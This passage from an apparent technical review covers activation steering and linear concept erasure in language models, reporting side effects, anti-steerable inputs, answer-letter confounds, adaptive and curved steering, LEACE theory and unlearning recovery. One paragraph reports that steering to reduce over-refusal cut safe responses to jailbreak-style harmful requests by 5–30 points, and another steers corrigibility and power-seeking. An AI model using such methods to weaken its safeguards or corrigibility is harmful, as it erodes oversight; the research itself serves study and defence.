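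Some activation methods express the concept more strongly than prompting if the user accepts more side effects, so the result also doesn't mean that prompting is always better. A researcher can increase α gradually, but a prompt has no equivalent setting. In one test on English prompts, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.41 points in the larger model, compared with 1.08 for the main prompt. A blunter prompt, which told the model to bring up the concept even if it made no sense, raised the score by 1.45 points but reduced relevance to the question by 0.51, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. In the smaller model, the blunt prompt raised the concept score by only 0.77 points, compared with 1.31 for A-PSR.

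Weak steering sometimes improved performance, but the gains depended on the steering direction. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, some weak interventions raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers reversed the direction, these gains disappeared or turned into losses. This suggests that the gains came from a connection between the concept and the test. If any small disturbance could have produced them, they would have appeared in both directions.

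### Prompts in other languages

Side effects can also grow when the prompts change. Yang and colleagues chose one steering strength for each method using English prompts, then used the same strength on versions of the prompts in four other languages. For three methods, the table shows the change in English followed by the average change in the four other languages. Changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, on scales from 0 to 2.

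| Model and method | Gain in concept score: English / other | Loss of relevance: English / other | Loss of fluency: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| 2B, main prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
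| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| 9B, main prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

In the smaller model, steering with difference-of-means vectors expressed the concept equally well in other languages but reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A researcher who measured only the intended change would have concluded that the vectors generalise perfectly.

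Among the methods with a clear overall benefit in English, relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of 13 methods in the smaller model and 14 of 15 in the larger one. Fluency fell more for 9 of 13 and 10 of 15, respectively. These counts include prompting and fine-tuning, so the problem isn't unique to steering vectors.

### Different methods, different side effects

Two interventions with the same purpose can have different side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered refusal, social bias, extrinsic hallucination (claims supported by neither the prompt nor the training data) and intrinsic hallucination (claims that contradict the prompt), and measured the effects on 18 datasets.

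Two of the methods reduced extrinsic hallucinations in Llama but had opposite effects on intrinsic hallucinations. Adding the first principal component of the example activations made intrinsic hallucinations less common, while adding a difference of means computed from multiple-choice questions made them more common. The methods differ in their examples, their calculation and the tokens to which they add the vector, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

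Siu and colleagues summarised side effects as "entanglement", the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

For example, if one of four scores changes by 10 percentage points and the others stay the same, entanglement is √(100/4) = 5 points. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as losses.

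Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgments. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Entanglement for reasoning was always below 2%. Steering refusal lowered accuracy on moral judgments by up to 26%. Steering against hallucinations also changed how often models agreed with left-leaning rather than right-leaning statements. The shifts ranged from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left. These results suggest that testing one model for side effects may be of little use for predicting them in another, although the ranking of methods was stable across three sizes of Qwen.

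Entanglement also depends on how researchers choose the steering strength. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, steering refusal or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target usually reduced entanglement again. This worked less well for bias, because the prompts that test for bias were too similar to ordinary ones.

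The researchers suggest superposition as a possible cause of the entanglement, but their experiments didn't test it.

### Tests close to the target

Tests of general ability can miss damage to behaviours closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
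- Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour stays the same on ordinary inputs.
- Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same on unusual or misleading inputs.

Researchers tested five steering methods in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, they steered models to trust information in the prompt when it contradicted their training. The related behaviour was answering correctly from memory when the prompt contained no such information. To test robustness, they added a statement on a similar topic that didn't answer the question. For example, if the question was who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, the added statement might name the 1996 winner.

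The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering with a difference of means. In the first column, the correct answer is the one in the prompt.

| Model | New information in the prompt | No added information | Distracting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
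| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Steering had the intended effect and barely changed answers from memory, except for a five-point fall in Llama-3.2-3B. But it made the models much worse at ignoring irrelevant information, and accuracy with distracting statements fell by 10–25 percentage points across all five methods. Steering apparently made the models rely more on whatever was in the prompt, whether or not it answered the question. It mostly preserved general abilities, but some of the learned vectors seriously impaired them, and one lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 27 points.

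In the other task, Goyal and Daumé steered models to answer harmless requests they had been wrongly refusing. Compliance with these requests usually rose, and the rate of safe responses to plainly harmful requests never fell by more than 10 percentage points. But that rate fell by 5–30 points on harmful requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers included examples of the behaviour they wanted to preserve when computing the vectors, but the results were similar without those examples.

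### Social bias

Research on social bias includes some of the most favourable results for steering. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight vectors, each for a different kind of bias, such as age, gender or race. After tuning on BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes, the vectors improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and 1% on StereoSet. They did better than prompting in every case. SteerScope's finding in favour of prompting came from a different comparison, which weighed the expression of many concepts against a broad set of side effects.

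A better bias score can also hide an off-target effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference. Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which would make unrelated behaviours harder to steer separately.

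## Steering on new inputs, and steering that adapts to the input

A steering vector v is usually the average of the differences dᵢ between activations with and without a behaviour, where i numbers the examples. Adding αv to every activation, for a fixed α, makes the same change on every input, even though the difference between having and lacking the behaviour may depend on the input. If we write dᵢ = v + eᵢ, the errors eᵢ average to zero over the examples because v is the mean of the dᵢ, but they need not average to zero over other inputs.

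The days of the week are an extreme case. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges them roughly in a circle when it answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). On a circle, "one day later" is a rotation, so the change from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the change from Thursday to Friday. The seven changes lead back to the starting point, so they sum to zero, and a steering vector for "one day later" made by averaging them would do nothing.

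A constant shift can also fail because later layers respond to it differently on different inputs. In the formula α(v·w) for the change in an output, w varies with the input. If v·w is positive for some inputs and negative for others, the same vector strengthens the behaviour on the first group and weakens it on the second.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions and goals. In each dataset, they used 40% of the questions to build the steering vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and 50% for testing.

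For each test question, Tan and colleagues took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope of the line is the steerability. For example, if the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over this range, the steerability is 3/3 = 1. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose the answer that shows it, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

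Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset included anti-steerable inputs, which have negative slopes, and in several datasets these were almost half of the inputs. Slopes sometimes fell into two groups, as in a dataset about preferring immediate rewards. A dataset's average slope would hide this variation, because large effects in opposite directions can average to a modest positive one.

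Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Suppose each unit of steering raises the score difference by s because of the answer's meaning, and also favours the letter A by b. The slope is then s + b when A marks the behaviour and s − b when B does. If b is larger than s, half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the average slope, s, is positive.

Tan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by randomising the letters, so that each one marked the behaviour equally often. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter varied between datasets, and so did the effect of whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". These two factors explained much of the variance in steerability in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

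### When the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked when the instructions changed. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, they added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the user's message, or replaced the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) with it. They then steered the model with a vector computed under different instructions.

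Vectors that worked well under the original instructions usually worked under the new ones too. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability under the original and new instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steerability was lower on average under the new instructions, particularly in Qwen. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original instructions and 0.59 under the new ones. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

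Steering generalised somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions, although this relationship was weak in Llama. That is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. The intended effect can also carry over while side effects grow, as happened when SteerScope tested difference-of-means vectors in other languages.

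These results also bear on the linear representation hypothesis. A steering vector that works on inputs similar to the examples it was made from is evidence only of local linearity, because any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Steering reliably on other inputs requires the same direction to work across the activation space.

### Predicting reliability from the examples

Braun used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat to look for properties of the examples that predict whether steering will be reliable. One such property was directional agreement, which is high when the individual differences dᵢ point in similar directions. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement.

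When the differences agree little with one another, v describes each of them poorly. Suppose all the differences have length one and the average cosine between two of them is c. With many examples, the average cosine between a difference and v is then about √c. If c is 0.04, this is 0.2, and a difference with that cosine has only 4% of its squared length along v, even though v is still the best constant summary of the examples.

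The other predictor was separability, meaning how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along v. Braun found that steering was more reliable for better-separated behaviours. A common measure of separability is the distance between the two group means divided by the spread within each group. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a dividing line halfway between the means misclassifies 31% of activations when this ratio is 1 and 7% when it is 3.

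Changing the format of the examples made less difference. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but both predictors are useful in practice because researchers can compute them before steering.

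### Steering towards a meaning or a letter

A steering vector can look reliable because the test uses the same answer format as the examples used to compute it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the meaning of an answer from its letter in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. When they computed the vectors, A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters in the test questions without changing the vectors.

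Suppose a vector is meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected". If A now means "expected", a vector that controls the judgment should make A more likely, while one that controls the letter should still make C more likely. The table gives the average effects in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length. An effect of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 2.7.

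| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

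The vectors pushed the model toward the original letter more than toward the intended meaning under all five new letter assignments, and under two of them they moved the model away from the intended meaning on average. This is the kind of contamination described earlier, because the two sets of examples differed in their answer letters as well as in the judgment. These vectors were more prone to it than those of Tan and colleagues because the letters were fixed.

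Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to a small part of each vector, its projection onto the directions that most affect the model's preference between letters. This part had 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the shift towards the original letter. Removing it didn't make the vectors follow the meaning any better. The letter effect almost disappeared when the researchers instead took activations from the end of the described situation, before the answer options.

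The result doesn't hold for every model and task. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter in a larger NormBank test, which also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. It did the same on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, while the other three models followed the letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments of actions, the vectors followed the meaning on average under all five new assignments.

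Two other papers from 2026 found similar confusions. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, when the models made mistakes on one logical task, they almost always answered "entailment" instead of "contradiction". A vector computed from successes and failures therefore captured a preference for one label, whether or not it captured any reasoning. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tested copying a whole activation from one multiple-choice prompt to another. When both prompts used the same letters for their options, the model chose the intended option in 75.3% of cases. When the second prompt numbered its options instead, the model chose the intended one in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 32.0% without any intervention, and in 44.0% it answered with a letter that wasn't among the options.

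A steering vector's effect on multiple-choice answers can also differ from its effect on free-form responses. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat and had three language models grade the free-form responses. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on the free-form responses. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed the multiple-choice test but increased sycophancy in the free-form responses.

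### Different clusters, different directions

If different groups of inputs need different changes, the average change may suit none of them. Suppose half of the inputs need the change (1, 2) and the other half need (1, −2). The average is (1, 0), which makes no change to the second entry. Doubling the strength gives (2, 0), which overshoots the first entry and still doesn't change the second.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) looked for such groups in layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its main example was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. It used k-means to cluster the activations of non-corrigible responses, then computed a separate steering vector from each cluster to the matching corrigible responses. These vectors differed substantially from the overall vector and formed groups of their own. The same analysis of seven other concepts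 found clearer clusters for behaviours such as power-seeking than for tones such as humour.

This experiment compares directions and doesn't test whether steering each cluster with its own vector works better. Part of the difference could also be statistical. If a cluster contains activations that happen to lie far to one side, their partners will on average lie closer to the middle, so the cluster's vector will point partly towards the middle even if the behaviour requires the same shift everywhere.

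Curveball steering, which Raval and colleagues propose, lets the direction vary without explicit clusters. It describes each activation by about 20 curved coordinates, which come from running principal component analysis on the activation's entries and their products. It adds a fixed vector in these coordinates, converts the result back into an activation, and restores the part of the original activation that the coordinates didn't capture. Because the coordinates are curved, the fixed vector produces a different step in activation space depending on the starting activation.

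The table compares this method with a difference of means. The first four rows give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The other rows give the increase in a language model's rating of the tone, out of 100.

| Target | Llama-3.2-1B: constant / curved | Phi-3.5-mini: constant / curved |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 / 47 | 2.9 / 14.9 |
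| Wealth-seeking | 15 / 28 | 2.3 / 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 / 24 | 0.6 / 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 / 17 | 2.1 / 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 / 19.5 | 85 / 100 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 / 26.1 | 61 / 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 / 28.2 | 85 / 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 / 37.9 | 90 / 90 |

Curved steering was better for most behaviours, but in Llama it did worse on three of the four tones and on corrigibility. The researchers demonstrated the clusters using corrigibility in Llama, so even where several local directions exist, a method that adapts to them won't necessarily work better. These figures all measure efficacy, so they don't show whether curved steering has fewer side effects.

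The method usually needs far more data than a difference of means. Raval and colleagues generated about 2,000 to 5,000 examples per concept and fitted the coordinates to 1,500–2,000 activations. The fitting time grows with the cube of the number of activations. During generation, the method compares each new activation with every stored one. This takes thousands of times more computation than adding a vector, but still much less than running the model.

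### Steering only when the target is present

Another way to adapt is to keep the vector and change its strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each steered layer. The gate is a linear classifier that estimates how strongly a token's activation h resembles the content to be removed:

g(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ·h + c)))

If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, the model receives

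h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

A gate value near 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a value near 1 applies the full intervention. The method addresses specificity because it should barely change activations on text without the target content.

The researchers tested it on reducing toxic language. They trained the gates on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, averaging the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for individual tokens. To avoid fitting noise, they first reduced the activations to five principal components. The test prompts came from a different dataset. For each method, they chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by more than 3%.

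They also compared the gate with three earlier methods that adapt to the input. CAST switches steering on or off depending on how similar an activation is to a chosen direction. MERA scales the change by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that should produce almost no change on harmless inputs. The table shows the average toxicity of the responses.

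| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means with gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

MMLU accuracy was nearly the same with and without the gate. The gain probably arose because a gated vector does less damage to ordinary text, so the researchers could use a higher strength before reaching their limits. The gate also reduced toxicity when they combined it with two other steering methods.

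A second experiment shows that a gate can't improve the vector itself. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. When the prompt was an unrelated story about an old man in a forest, ordinary steering made the model write about computer code, while the gated version continued the story. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated version stopped mentioning bananas, but instead of refusing, it produced incoherent text about numbers and files.

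The gate needs only one additional set of 32 sentences and about one inner product per token in each steered layer. But it is itself a simplified picture, fitted to a small sample, and it works only if a linear classifier can recognise the target. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that an uninformative gate makes the method behave like ordinary steering. The target can also be hard to recognise when harmless inputs resemble it, as Siu and colleagues found with social bias.

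### Following a curve

When activations lie on a curve, moving them in a straight line can take them off the curve. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre, in a region that doesn't correspond to any particular day. The proof that patching can push activations outside their natural distribution uses a similar geometric fact.

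Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along straight and curved paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them. They then moved from one answer to another in 50 steps, along either a straight line or the curve, and replaced the model's activation with the point at each step.

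Along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day or month. To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered output distributions and calculated the average distance from it along each path:

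| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The distance was about 2.8 times smaller on the curved paths. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than to a straight line, which suggests that the curve matters to the model's computation.

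The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so they differ only in between. This difference matters for steering vectors because researchers choose a strength without knowing where along the line it will put a given input. If they can insert the activation for "Thursday" directly, however, the curved path has no advantage.

This method, which the researchers call manifold steering, also requires a concept with a known order or shape, and examples of every value. They extended it to words arranged on a grid, where it changed a word's row and left its column almost the same. It isn't clear how to draw such a curve for refusal or honesty, whose values have no obvious order.

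### Removing the most sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, proposed correcting the constant vector instead of replacing it. They defined a loss L(v) that is low when steering with v makes a chosen first word likely, such as "I" for the refusal "I can't help with that". For a small change d to the vector,

L(v + d) ≈ L(v) + g·d + ½dᵀHd

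where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, in absolute terms, are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers amplify changes along these directions strongly and differently from one input to the next. Their correction subtracts the projection of v onto the 15 sharpest directions.

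These directions held only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but a small component can matter a lot where the curvature is high. If 3% of the squared length lies in directions with 100 times the curvature of the rest, they account for 3/(3 + 0.97), or about three quarters, of the curvature term. The directions also barely overlapped with the top principal components of the activations, so ranking directions by variance wouldn't have found them.

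The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In free-form responses on positive sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 combinations of model, layer and task. The largest differences were in refusal of harmful requests. Qwen refused 78% of them without steering. The original vector, which was meant to increase refusal, lowered this to 36–44%, while the corrected one raised it to 88–98%. Llama refused 62% without steering, 24–52% with the original vector and 74–76% with the corrected one. Reversing the original vector's sign was less effective than correcting it. On sycophancy, the original vector made the models less honest, and the corrected one did too, but by less.

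The explanation for these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. Azizi and colleagues report that steering with the sharp part alone reverses the intended behaviour. Their evidence is that the model preferred the unwanted word on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. But random vectors gave rates of 60–86% in most conditions, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the sharp directions work against the behaviour. The measure also differs from Tan and colleagues' definition of anti-steerable inputs, which depends on how the preference changes with steering strength.

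The correction may also reduce side effects. In Llama, it cut the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-word probabilities by a factor of three to four. But that divergence includes the intended change, and the main experiments scored only the target behaviours.

Computing the correction required 12 prompts in addition to the 20 pairs of examples used to compute each vector, and took less than two minutes per layer on one graphics processor. It adds no computation during generation, since the result is still a single vector applied on every input. Removing more directions doesn't always improve the results. For sycophancy in Llama, they were best with five directions removed and worse with 25.

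## Linear concept erasure: what it removes, what survives and what it damages

Linear concept erasure aims to remove a concept from a model's activations, so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. Researchers use it to keep classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender or race. They also use it to test whether a model's outputs depend on a concept, by erasing the concept and measuring how the outputs change. In both uses, erasure can leave the concept recoverable, remove other information, or do both.

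### From repeated projection to a single one

The simplest eraser projects out one direction, so its effect depends on which direction is chosen. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which takes the direction from a linear classifier trained to predict the concept. Projecting each activation h onto the null space of the classifier's weight vector w makes w·h zero, so the classifier gives the same output for every input. A new classifier can often still predict the concept from the remaining dimensions, so INLP trains another one, projects again, and repeats. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

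*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that its main method, a single projection called Mean Projection, hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Mean Projection also disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by how many of their nearest neighbours randomly chosen words kept. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of biased associations between words.

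### The equal-means theorem

*LEACE* explains why one projection can suffice. It proves that three statements are equivalent:

- No linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness.
- Every class of the concept has the same mean activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.

The theorem covers convex losses, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. Equal class means are enough because a linear classifier's average convex loss over a class is never lower than its loss at the class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, the classifier makes the same prediction there for every class, so it cannot beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, making a constant guess vary slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

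For a concept with two values, let c be the vector of covariances between the activation's entries and the concept. It points along the difference between the two class means. A linear map erases the concept exactly when it sends c to zero. Many maps do this, including the one that sends everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

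h' = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

- μ is the mean activation, and subtracting it centres the data.
- W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions.
- Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening, so that the formula subtracts the result in the original coordinates.

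With a two-valued concept and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

h' = h − c × (a·(h − μ))/(a·c), where a = Σ⁻¹c

The vector a is the direction whose inner product with the activation best predicts the concept. LEACE measures the concept along a and subtracts it along c, whereas an orthogonal projection uses one direction for both. The two methods agree when the activations are white, because a and c are then parallel. This is the case Gaintseva and colleagues' proof covered.

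### A concept with equal means

Equal class means don't imply that the concept is gone. Suppose an activation x = (x₁, x₂) takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and the concept is z = x₁x₂. The class z = 1 contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the class z = −1 contains the other two points. Both means are (0, 0), so c is zero and LEACE leaves every activation as it was. Yet multiplying the two entries recovers z every time. A later MLP could do the same with two units, since

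ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

is 2 when z = 1 and 0 when z = −1.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee applies to loss and not to accuracy. The linear rule "guess z = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1" is right at three of the four points, or 75% of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because its loss is lowest when all its weights are zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, noting that a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other when the class means are equal.

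The same geometry matters when someone trains a classifier for another task on erased activations, such as a sentiment classifier on activations with gender erased. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that the predictions of a two-class classifier can't reveal the erased concept, provided that no thresholded linear rule predicts the concept from the activations. This condition is stricter than equal means, and the 75% rule violates it.

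With more classes, a classifier's predictions can fully reveal the erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues placed four clusters of activations in the four quadrants of a plane, with the concept alternating between neighbouring quadrants as in the example above. A four-class classifier with weights along (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. Each class score is a linear function of the activation, but picking the highest score is not linear. Earlier work had assumed that a final linear layer, such as the one that scores a language model's next word, couldn't recover an erased concept. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training on an ordinary task would produce it.

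### How much survives in practice

Evidence that concepts survive erasure is older than INLP. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word vectors. Bias fell sharply by the methods' own definition, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover gender from those distances.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to recover concepts after LEACE. The table shows their accuracy.

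| Data and concept | Before erasure | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender of the person | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Word vectors, male-biased or female-biased | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Word vectors, male-biased, female-biased or neutral | 100% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Tweets, dialect as a proxy for race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

The word vectors' labels come from each word's position along a single gender direction, so the remaining dimensions carried nearly the same information in nonlinear form. LEACE did make the concepts harder to extract, but by much less than nonlinear erasers did. For gender in biographies, the description length, which measures how much effort a network needs to learn the labels, rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits with LEACE and to between 192 and 237 kilobits with three nonlinear methods.

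A model's next layer can turn information that survives linear erasure back into a linear form. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE after the first layer to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the measure's variance before erasure, and a refitted probe explained none afterward. But after the next layer's attention step, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the untouched model. The erasure also made redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance, harder to decode. The score for redshift fell by 0.105 at the point of erasure. At the end of the encoder it was still 0.054 lower, a larger drop than the 0.023 for the erased measure.

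Refitting a classifier for another task can also undo part of the benefit of erasure. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT, an older language model, using biographies labelled by gender and by 28 professions. For each profession, the researchers compared the share of women and the share of men whom a classifier labelled correctly. After erasure, the typical gap between these shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. According to Ravfogel and colleagues' result, a classifier with many classes can leak gender in this way, but the experiment doesn't establish that such leakage caused the gap to widen.

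A related problem affects unlearning, which removes knowledge by changing a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being true. They made the networks forget one clause while still recognising the rest, then trained them further on only the other clauses. They counted a clause as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time within 60 epochs (passes through the data).

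| Unlearning method | Networks that recovered the clause | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the clause | 83% | 14 epochs |
| Reversing training on the clause | 46% | 37 epochs |
| Training a new network to imitate the old one on other clauses | 0% | – |

The first two methods had barely altered the weights that encode the clause, and further training moved those weights almost directly back towards their original values. The new network had learned a different encoding, with no trace of the old one. These results don't transfer directly to projections, which can stay in place while a model trains. However, *LEACE* leaves open whether a model trained this way would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

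### What disappears along with the concept

Erasure also damages features that correlate with the concept, even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose x = (z, p), where z is the concept and p is a useful feature. Both have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance of x with z is

c = (1, 0.6)

The first entry is z itself, so it predicts z perfectly, and a = (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts z × (1, 0.6) and returns

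x' = (0, p − 0.6z)

The second entry now has variance 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so p has lost 36% of its variance. Returning (0, p) would not erase the concept, because p predicts z. The table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | Output | Average squared change | Share of p's variance still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0, p − 0.6z) | 1.36 | 64% |
| Orthogonal projection that removes c | (−0.44, 0.74) × (p − 0.6z) | 1.53 | 64% |
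| INLP after one round | (0, p) | 1 | 100%, but p still predicts z |
| INLP after two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 | 0% |

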